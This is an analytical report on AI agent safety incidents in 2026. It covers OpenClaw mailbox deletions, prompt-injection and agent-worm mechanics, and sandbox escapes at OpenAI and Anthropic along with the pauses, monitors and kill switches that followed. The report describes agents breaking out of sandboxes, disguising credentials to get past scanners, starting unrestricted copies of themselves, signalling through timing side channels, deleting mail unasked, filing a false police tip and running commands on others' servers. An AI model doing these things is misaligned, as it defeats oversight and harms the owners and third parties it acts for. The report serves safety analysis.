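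Tinkoff and colleagues defined agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps on their own. That definition covers both an agent that sorts support requests and asks before sending a reply and one that changes live systems without asking anyone. The rise from 27% to 40% is therefore good evidence that large firms are delegating more work to agents, but little evidence of how much access those agents are given.

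## OpenClaw and personal agents with access to a whole computer

Surveys of companies reveal little about the agents that people install for themselves. The best known of these agents is OpenClaw, a free, open-source program by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. He published the first version in November 2025 and renamed it several times before settling on OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. That week the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which helped make OpenClaw famous.

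### What OpenClaw can reach

OpenClaw is a harness and doesn't include a language model. The user installs it on a computer, links it to a model such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's GPT models, and connects a messaging app. The software consultancy Thoughtworks explains in *So, you want to run OpenClaw?* that the program began as a link between WhatsApp and a coding agent, then gained plug-ins for email, calendars and web browsing. The user can text it a task from a phone, and it does the task on the computer at home with the files and accounts it finds there.

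A Singapore government guide, IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), lists typical jobs for OpenClaw, such as compiling research from several websites, drafting emails and coordinating schedules. Businesses can also have it answer customers on messaging platforms. Users extend it with skills, which are folders of instructions for particular tasks. Many skills come from strangers, so installing one means trusting whoever wrote it.

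Reliable adoption figures are scarce because people run OpenClaw on their own machines. On 2 March 2026 the project had 247,000 stars on GitHub and 47,700 forks, which are copies that other programmers can modify. A star is closer to a bookmark than an installation. *Agents of Chaos*, a university study by Shapira, Sahil and colleagues of agents with their own mail and chat accounts, reports 2.6 million agents registered on Moltbook. That isn't a count of users either, since one person can register many agents and journalists have joined the site by posing as agents. These figures show great interest, but they don't measure how many people have given OpenClaw access to their mail.

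### Limits on who gives orders

OpenClaw's *Security* calls the project's defaults "conservative". The gateway, the process that connects the chat apps to the agent, accepts connections only from the same computer. Thoughtworks warns that anyone who can reach the control connection gets every permission the agent has. If a stranger messages the agent directly, most chat channels reply with a pairing code and don't process the message. The agent works only in group chats on an allowlist, and usually only when somebody mentions it. But the container version accepts outside connections by default, and a few workplace channels trust every member of the workspace.

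These defaults restrict who can give the agent orders, but they do much less to restrict what it can do for its owner. OpenClaw has a sandbox for untrusted code, but it was still off by default in version 2.0, which the OpenClaw Foundation released on 30 August 2026. The Register, a technology news site, criticized this and found that OpenClaw stored passwords and access keys without encrypting them. Its reviewer concluded that the new version was easier to install but not secure by default. In January, one of the project's maintainers had warned that OpenClaw was far too dangerous for people who don't understand a command line, and easier installation attracts those people.

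OpenClaw has also expanded the uses it supports. Its security guidance used to assume one trusted person per gateway, but a later version says OpenClaw also supports a team whose members trust each other. Both versions warn that if some of the people sharing an agent are hostile, OpenClaw can't protect the others from them.

### How Summer Yue lost her mail

In February 2026, OpenClaw deleted email belonging to Summer Yue. Fortune (2026) gives her title at Meta as director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research". Nearly everything known about the case comes from her posts on X.

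Yue had first tried the agent on a small practice inbox, where it did well enough to earn her trust, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026). She had also deleted every line she could find in its instruction files that told it to be proactive, according to her reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Then she let it work on her real inbox and told it to confirm with her before acting.

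The real inbox was much bigger, and Yue believes its size caused the failure. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue thinks the summary dropped her instruction not to act, and that the agent went back to what it had been doing with the practice inbox. It started deleting mail without asking.

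She tried to stop it from her phone and couldn't. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote in the post that International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces. The agent apologized afterwards and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but that promise is unreliable if the next compaction can remove it.

Accounts of the damage differ. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while the headline of the entry in AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* states only that it "reportedly tried" to delete them. Yue's post gives no number. Her explanation is a plausible guess that nobody has independently confirmed, and she wrote that she might have missed one of the "be proactive" lines.

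The agent did the harm through access Yue had given it when she connected it to her mail. She meant to keep the final decision, but her safeguard was an instruction in the agent's conversation. If the harness had enforced an approval prompt before each deletion, compaction wouldn't have mattered, because the prompt wouldn't have depended on the agent's memory. If she is right about the cause, her trial run couldn't have exposed the problem, because the practice inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

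Jack Luo, a computer science student, described a stranger but milder incident the same month. He had set up his OpenClaw agent to explore its abilities and join sites for agents, such as Moltbook. He later found it had made him a profile on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site, and was screening possible matches. Luo hadn't asked for this, and said the profile didn't represent him authentically. Again, the agent had no barrier to get past, and its instructions were broad enough to allow something its owner hadn't thought of.

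Sometimes a computer's owner doesn't know that OpenClaw is on it. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an attack on users of Cline, an AI coding assistant, that began with a prompt injection and ended with OpenClaw installed on thousands of systems without consent. The attacker gave it full access to each system. An agent that can operate everything on a computer is as useful to an attacker as to the computer's owner, though this attack isn't evidence that OpenClaw itself is unreliable.

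### Why a sandbox would not have saved the mail

Running OpenClaw in a virtual machine would have protected the other files on Yue's Mac mini, but not her email. The agent reached the mailbox through an account she had connected, and it would have needed the same account inside the virtual machine to do the job.

NVIDIA's NemoClaw adds a sandbox to OpenClaw. According to NVIDIA's *What Is the Simplest Way to Add Privacy and Security Controls* (2026), it applies a policy before OpenClaw starts that lets the agent write to only two folders and contact only listed network addresses. If the agent tries another address, NemoClaw blocks the connection and asks the operator whether to allow it. This limits damage to the computer and stops the agent from sending files to an unknown server. But an agent that manages email needs the mail service on the list, so it can still delete and send messages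 through that service. In the Cowork leak, documents similarly left through an address Anthropic had approved.

Willison's external sandboxes can add a credential to a request as it leaves, so code inside the sandbox never sees the credential. This prevents a hijacked agent from stealing it, but the agent can still use the account.

Thoughtworks describes sandboxing as a choice about what the owner is willing to let the agent access and what the owner is willing to lose. It knows of no proven safe way to run an agent with this many permissions, and recommends a separate, expendable machine with a strict network allowlist.

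Narrower permissions inside each account would help more. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, distinguishes between what an agent can reach and what it is allowed to do there. In its example, an agent that handled gym bookings was limited in which service it could call, but not in whose reservation it could change. An owner might let an agent read and sort email and write drafts, but not send or delete anything. But the owner would then have to do the sending and deleting, which is part of the work people want to hand over.

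### Instructions from strangers

No one was attacking Yue's agent. But anyone who knows a mailbox's address can send text to it, which makes prompt injection particularly hard to avoid.

Suppose an agent sorts its owner's mail every morning. A stranger sends what looks like a question about an invoice, but includes instructions for the agent to forward recent letters from the owner's bank. The model receives the owner's request and the stranger's text in one input and has to work out which to obey. If it gets this wrong, it forwards the letters from the owner's account, over a connection that the sandbox must allow. OpenClaw's pairing codes don't help, because the stranger never contacts the agent through a chat app, and the agent opens the message only because its owner asked it to read the mail.

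Willison calls the combination of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to communicate with the outside the "lethal trifecta". Following Fowler's *Agentic Email* (2026), Thoughtworks points out that a mailbox provides all three, and it considers data theft likely for any agent that has them.

"Likely" is probably too strong for a single message to an agent running on one of the best models, since Anthropic's tests found that those models resist most attacks. But an attacker can easily send more emails, and OpenClaw's users can choose any model, including ones that may resist far less well. Removing any part of the trifecta helps a great deal. An agent that can read mail but can't send anything could still be fooled, but it would have no easy way to pass on the bank's letters.

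### Green's argument about worms

An injected instruction can also tell the agent to pass it on. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) considers whether agents could carry a worm, which is malicious software that spreads from one machine to the next by copying itself. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, says he tries hard not to work on AI and presents the essay mostly as refereeing other people's arguments.

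Green begins with the message board that OpenAI's agents set up in a shared package service. He mentions similar incidents at Anthropic and Google and suspects there are more to find. He adds that OpenAI's alignment researchers have shown that models will spread self-replicating prompt injections, which make an agent copy them to places where other agents will read them. He notes that nobody has yet seen such an attack in the wild.

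In a passage that Willison quotes, Green uses these pieces to describe the two parts of a worm, a payload that hijacks an agent and an agent that carries the payload to the next one. OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes, yet they left each other instructions in the shared package service, which changed what the recipients did. Green then imagines email, Slack, shared documents or WhatsApp in place of the package service, and separately owned personal agents such as Meta's Muse in place of the training runs. The result, he writes, is "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs".

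If he is right, even a perfect sandbox around each agent isn't enough. The instructions travel through a channel the agents are supposed to use, so a sandbox that blocked it would also block their work.

OpenAI's agents are an imperfect comparison because they came from one company, had similar training in cooperation and were stuck on similar tasks, so they had reasons to look for each other's notes and follow them. Personal agents have different owners and tasks, and a worm would have to work on several different models. But agents receive email without having to look for it, and OpenClaw agents with different owners often run on the same few models.

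### What tests have shown, and some replies

Researchers had shown by March 2024 that prompts could copy themselves from one AI-powered assistant to another without anyone clicking on anything (Security Boulevard, *Self-Replicating AI Malware is Here😱 #ComPromptMized*, 2024). *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier on Security, 2026) explains how this would work with email. An attacker tricks an infected mail assistant into forwarding the malicious message to all its owner's contacts, whose assistants might then do the same.

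*Agent-to-Agent Worm Propagation in MCP-Based AI Systems*, which Yildirim and Kultekin presented at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2026, uses a stricter test. One agent reads a poisoned tool description and writes a message into a shared channel such as Slack or email. A second agent later reads the channel as part of its normal work. The attack counts as having spread only if the second agent then uses a tool in a way nobody intended. This rule is sensible because an agent that reads a malicious message and ignores it hasn't been compromised. Another group built a worm that can infect a widely deployed agent framework with a single message.

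Both groups ran their experiments in isolated environments. The experiments show that one agent can infect another, but not how far a worm would spread among agents in real use, where owners grant different permissions and mail providers filter out many malicious messages.

Lemmer-Webber (2026) made this prediction before Green's essay, in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*, published on 5 March 2026. She described the Cline attack, which she said affected about 4,000 users, as the first real hint of such a worm, though not yet a worm itself. Almost seven months later, Green still knew of no worm in the wild. That doesn't refute Lemmer-Webber's forecast, but it counts against her suggestion that a worm could arrive even sooner than "months".

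Readers of her essay discussed remedies in a forum thread, also titled *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*. One had built a chat bot whose model could look things up on Wikipedia but couldn't choose its server, channels or nickname, and reported that it "never escaped". Another, who promotes this way of restricting programs, called it the bare minimum for agents but doubted that it would be enough. The bot is a fair example of successful confinement, though it was safe partly because it had no access to anybody's mail.

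A week after Green's essay, the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, argued nearly the opposite in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, though he wasn't replying to Green. He thinks the real problem is poor construction, and that OpenAI's incident would have gone very differently in a properly configured sandbox. That may well be true of OpenAI's package service, but Green's worm would spread even through properly configured sandboxes, as long as they let mail in and out.

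Coder's chief executive recommends a scoring scheme that rates seven layers separately, including the network, the handling of credentials and whether the agent can take destructive actions. A limit that the agent can ignore gets 1 out of 4 for strength. Yue's request that the agent confirm before acting would score no higher, however good the sandbox around the agent was.

### Did the large developers follow?

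OpenAI was building agents that act for people online before OpenClaw existed. In January 2025 it released Operator, which worked in a browser on OpenAI's servers. In October 2025 it launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser whose agent could act on websites where the user was logged in. OpenClaw was new in combining such access with access to the files, messages and command line of its owner's computer.

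On 14 February 2026 Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a nonprofit foundation would take over OpenClaw. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Steinberger would work on the next generation of personal agents. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus that month, but by May the company was internally testing ClawPilot, a desktop environment based on it. In China, Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on OpenClaw. The Chinese government restricted its use in state agencies and banks in March, while several local governments announced support for an industry around it.

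With OpenClaw, user demand clearly came first. No large company promoted it at the start, and users connected their own accounts despite public warnings. Martin Fowler, a software engineer and author, sees a serious danger in letting an agent handle email but finds the prospect "very appealing" because email constantly distracts him from interesting work. Thoughtworks has restricted OpenClaw on the computers it manages, but doubts it can keep the restriction indefinitely if such agents are as productive as their advocates claim.

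Developers are acting deliberately even when they are responding to demand. Steinberger built a program that needs broad permissions to be useful, and OpenAI hired him to work on more agents of this kind. Microsoft began testing a version within about three months of its chief executive's warning. These decisions are good evidence that large developers want to sell agents with access to people's personal accounts. They are weaker evidence about how much those agents will be allowed to do without asking, because neither the hire nor the internal test shows what the default settings will be.

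## How OpenAI and Anthropic cut back access after the incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic also took access away from agents in 2026, mostly in their own research and testing. Most of these stoppages lasted only days or weeks, but both companies introduced rules meant to last longer.

| Company | What it stopped or restricted | When | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its training environments | April | Resumed after about a month, with a new review process |
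| OpenAI | Employees' use of a long-running model | Mid-2026 | Limited access returned under monitoring |
| OpenAI | Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or go online | July | Staff let jobs restart one by one |
| Anthropic | Hacking tests and riskier training | After the July incidents | Most had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training of the latest models it meant to release | Announced 18 August | The pause lasted two weeks |
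| OpenAI | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| Anthropic | Live internet access in all internal evaluations | Announced 9 October | Still a new rule at the time of the announcement |

### A persistent model posts to GitHub

OpenAI's first pause came before it knew that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one internal test, the model tried to beat the record in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but it instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub. Its sandbox blocked outside connections, so it spent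 an hour finding a flaw, got out and posted its result publicly.

This was an escape, and earlier models had stopped trying at the same point. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest.

In another case, a security scanner blocked the model because its request contained a login. The model disguised the login to get past the scanner, and told the user it was doing so.

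OpenAI paused employees' access to the model. It built new tests from the failures it had seen, trained the model to remember its instructions during long jobs, and added a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work continues.

When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and the company rated everything the safeguards missed as low-severity. That rating seems too lenient. In one missed case, the model started a second copy of Codex with its limits switched off, which the task didn't require. In another, it tried to shut down every program it had permission to stop, and failed only because the command timed out.

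OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since, but that report covered one closely monitored model. During some of those weeks, other OpenAI agents were taking over the package service and breaking into Hugging Face, in tests that the company wasn't monitoring in the same way.

### The August pause

On 20 July, OpenAI also shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The company stopped all research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, and staff then decided job by job what else could restart.

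On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have hacking abilities that its safety rules class as "Critical".

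The announcement also set out new isolation rules, which require a stronger sandbox for jobs that run model-written code and for any software that a model's output could compromise. OpenAI designed its new network controls so that an agent can't get online by taking over a single job or supporting service. In July, taking over the package service was enough to get online. The company also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back permanent permissions. The strictest rules apply to Astra and to all hacking-related work.

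In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI later promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Both decisions had gone wrong before the July intrusion.

OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products during its August pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Altman wrote the same day that OpenAI still expected "to ship great new models soon" and that the pause affected later releases.

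Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed delay. An incident in September suggested that some safeguards weren't ready when the pause ended.

### Another way out, and training without the internet

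The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that on 20 September, a research model in training found a configuration error that gave it limited internet access, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. The incident falls somewhere between an escape and a misconfiguration, because OpenAI had restricted network access but configured part of the restrictions incorrectly.

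According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the connection within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the incident to 2 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes an 11-day pause ending on 1 October, which fits the later date better.

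To check its repairs, OpenAI told teams of agents to try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and configuration mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and used them to leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. They succeeded even though OpenAI had already hardened the environments and tested them with attacks during the two-week August pause.

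Some of the agents also communicated between environments that were meant to be isolated from each other. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that they used small differences in the timing of a processor's memory, with no network connection or shared writable file. Lampson described a similar channel in 1973.

OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses it found. It also says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that take some effort, or easy ones that the monitors would notice agents using.

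The most substantial restriction came when training resumed. OpenAI's frontier models now train without internet access and practice browsing on stored copies of web pages. An agent can get through a guarded connection by finding a flaw in the safeguards, so removing the connection leaves much less to attack, provided it is completely removed. OpenAI called this the responsible approach given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, so it may restore access if it thinks those have improved.

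Training on stored pages could also have a drawback. Anthropic suspects that its many simulated training environments made Claude more likely to assume that real systems were fake. A model trained only on copies of websites might learn the same habit and keep it when customers use the model on the live web.

OpenAI has also been reviewing its models' past activity since July, and by late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents. Many of these cases may have been minor, but Hugging Face was evidently far from the only outside organization affected.

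### Anthropic pauses its tests and some training

After its own July incidents, Anthropic paused outside companies' hacking tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its internal hacking tests. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. By the end of August, both kinds of hacking tests and most training had resumed. Some high-risk environments stayed off until a person could review them or a better monitor was ready.

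While the tests were paused, Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations for escapes. In evaluations that used its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. It found several misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

Outside testers now have to meet conditions before they can run unreleased models without the usual hacking filters. They should run tests offline by default and verify this before each one. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins, and confirm that the task has a solution. Their prompt should instruct the model not to go online, rather than falsely state that it can't. These conditions address the open connections, impossible tasks and false statements behind the earlier incidents. Tests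 that need internet access can still have it, but Anthropic and the tester first have to work out whether they can reliably stop a model that exceeds its assignment.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* also mentions that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Product teams stopped developing most new features for a time. Anthropic began the effort in early April, before the July incidents, and most of the reassigned teams had met their goals by early summer. Anthropic had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses, as its models became more capable and its employees ran more agents.

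As part of that effort, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to sensitive systems. In April, it also froze changes to its training environments after new ones were arriving faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Anthropic made these changes before July, but the failure was in evaluations. It says the security effort had missed these, especially the ones run by other companies.

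### A false tip to the police

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more cases of Claude acting on real websites in ways it shouldn't have. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip. It wrote that the sender remembered someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect. Anthropic thinks Claude was making up sample content, not trying to deceive anyone.

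The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. The police department called the delay "unacceptable". According to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, Anthropic told the police in the week of its public announcement, so about another week passed after it found the tip.

Claude's instructions prohibited some actions, such as logging in, but not submitting forms. In another test, a research model did know it should use a practice copy of a government form. But several times, when the copy failed to open or the model accidentally closed it, the model submitted the real form on the government's website.

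In other cases, models got around restrictions. Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and ran its own commands there to finish a calculation. Mythos 5 twice got data that normally costs money by using access codes that public websites give to visitors' browsers.

Anthropic considers all these cases much less serious than its earlier hacking incidents and believes they had little real-world effect. That is reasonable for the forms and the data. The university case is harder to distinguish from the earlier break-ins, because Claude ran commands on somebody else's server without permission, even if only to finish a calculation.

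None of these agents had to leave a sandbox to reach the websites. Anthropic has now cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, extending an earlier, narrower restriction. That would have prevented the incidents involving the false tip and the real government forms. It wouldn't have prevented one of the two cases involving paid data, because a company researcher was using Mythos 5 for ordinary work, not running an evaluation.

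### Monitors that block and monitors that alert

Anthropic's new monitor for high-risk tests checks for unexpected internet access and for attempts to escape or aggressively probe the test environment. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It is well suited to tests that are supposed to be offline. It would be much less likely to stop a false police tip, because the agent in that case was supposed to be online and submitting a form looks ordinary.

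Anthropic uses a modified version of the monitor in training, because a model that lost reward every time the monitor caught it could learn to hide its behavior instead of changing it.

OpenAI's monitoring system works in stages. A fast detector inspects the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. Anything suspicious goes to other models that read the monitored model's reasoning and actions, and then to agents that can investigate the full transcript. If they find a serious problem, the system alerts staff, who then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored.

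In August, OpenAI required this monitoring for training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, and for all of Astra's work with tools. By the end of October it also covered internal use of Codex. When OpenAI replayed records of the July attack through the expanded system, the system raised an alarm at a point about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The September alert is better evidence because the monitor caught a new incident as it happened, but one success doesn't show how many incidents the monitor misses.

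People can also dismiss correct warnings, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes rejected accurate flags on faulty training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use longer.

### How much of OpenAI's traffic the monitors could cover

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an outside check of OpenAI's monitoring by Rein, of METR, and Kaufman, of Redwood Research. For three weeks from 21 July, they studied internal code and documents and interviewed about a dozen OpenAI employees. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so their results don't cover the later expansion.

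CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that 75–94% of certain internal agent traffic was "eligible for monitoring". *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) specifies that this traffic came from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 and went through the Responses API, an interface that programs use to call OpenAI's models. The estimate has substantial uncertainty in both directions. For internal Codex traffic, the figure was 99.2%.

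These percentages are the share of traffic eligible for monitoring, and OpenAI may have examined only some of it. A monitor may also miss problems in the traffic it examines. If the range is right, 6–25% of Responses API traffic was outside the monitoring system.

Monitoring can cover a very high share of traffic and still miss the most dangerous work. That share counts a routine coding request the same as a request from an agent that is breaking into another company. Before July, OpenAI's monitors covered most of its internal coding agents but not the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

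OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and that the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses found in its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this.

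### Control Room stops a model's output

In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs quickly. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, every job must be registered and given an identification number. Jobs that involve agents also need an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.

Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running that model checks whether Control Room allows the job to continue. After an order to stop, the software blocks further requests within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the software briefly reuses recent answers from Control Room instead of getting a new one for every request. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

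An agent needs new output from its model to choose each action, so cutting off the model stops the agent even if the program around it ignores the order to stop. It doesn't necessarily stop the program itself, or anything the agent has already started. It also can't undo earlier actions. For example, cutting off Mythos 5 after it had published its malicious package would have left the package online.

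Control Room also relies on a person or a monitor to detect a problem and order the stop, which can take much longer than 35 seconds. In September, the alert came within 15 minutes. If responders had used their full 30 minutes to investigate, the model could have kept working for about 45 minutes before anyone gave the order. The Insider reports that the monitor can now order a stop itself, which would remove much of that delay. But a false alarm can then interrupt legitimate research, and OpenAI hasn't said how often that happens or published independent test results.

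If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room recovers. OpenAI already used this rule for research on frontier models in November and planned to extend it to other research within days. By contrast, Claude Code and GitLab by default let an agent continue when its sandbox can't start.

### Tighter research, wider products

Both companies placed most of these restrictions on their own research and testing. Over the same months, Anthropic made auto mode the default for many of its customers, and OpenAI made Auto-review easier to turn on.

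Axios reports that both companies also slowed some product releases or offered models to selected partners first, but that "neither is stopping". Most of the pauses ended quickly, but the extra isolation and monitoring continued, as did the offline training and testing. The companies adopted these measures themselves and can relax them if they become too expensive or competitors move ahead.

It makes sense to restrict research agents more than customers' agents, because research agents often run without the filters that block hacking, and some use models that the company hasn't finished training or never intends to release. The worst incidents of 2026 involved such agents.

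But that reason doesn't apply to the false police tip. It came from one of Anthropic's smaller models and required no hacking, so a filter against hacking would not have caught it. Any customer's agent that can fill in forms on the live web could do the same. Anthropic removed that access from its own evaluations, but customers can still give it to Claude.
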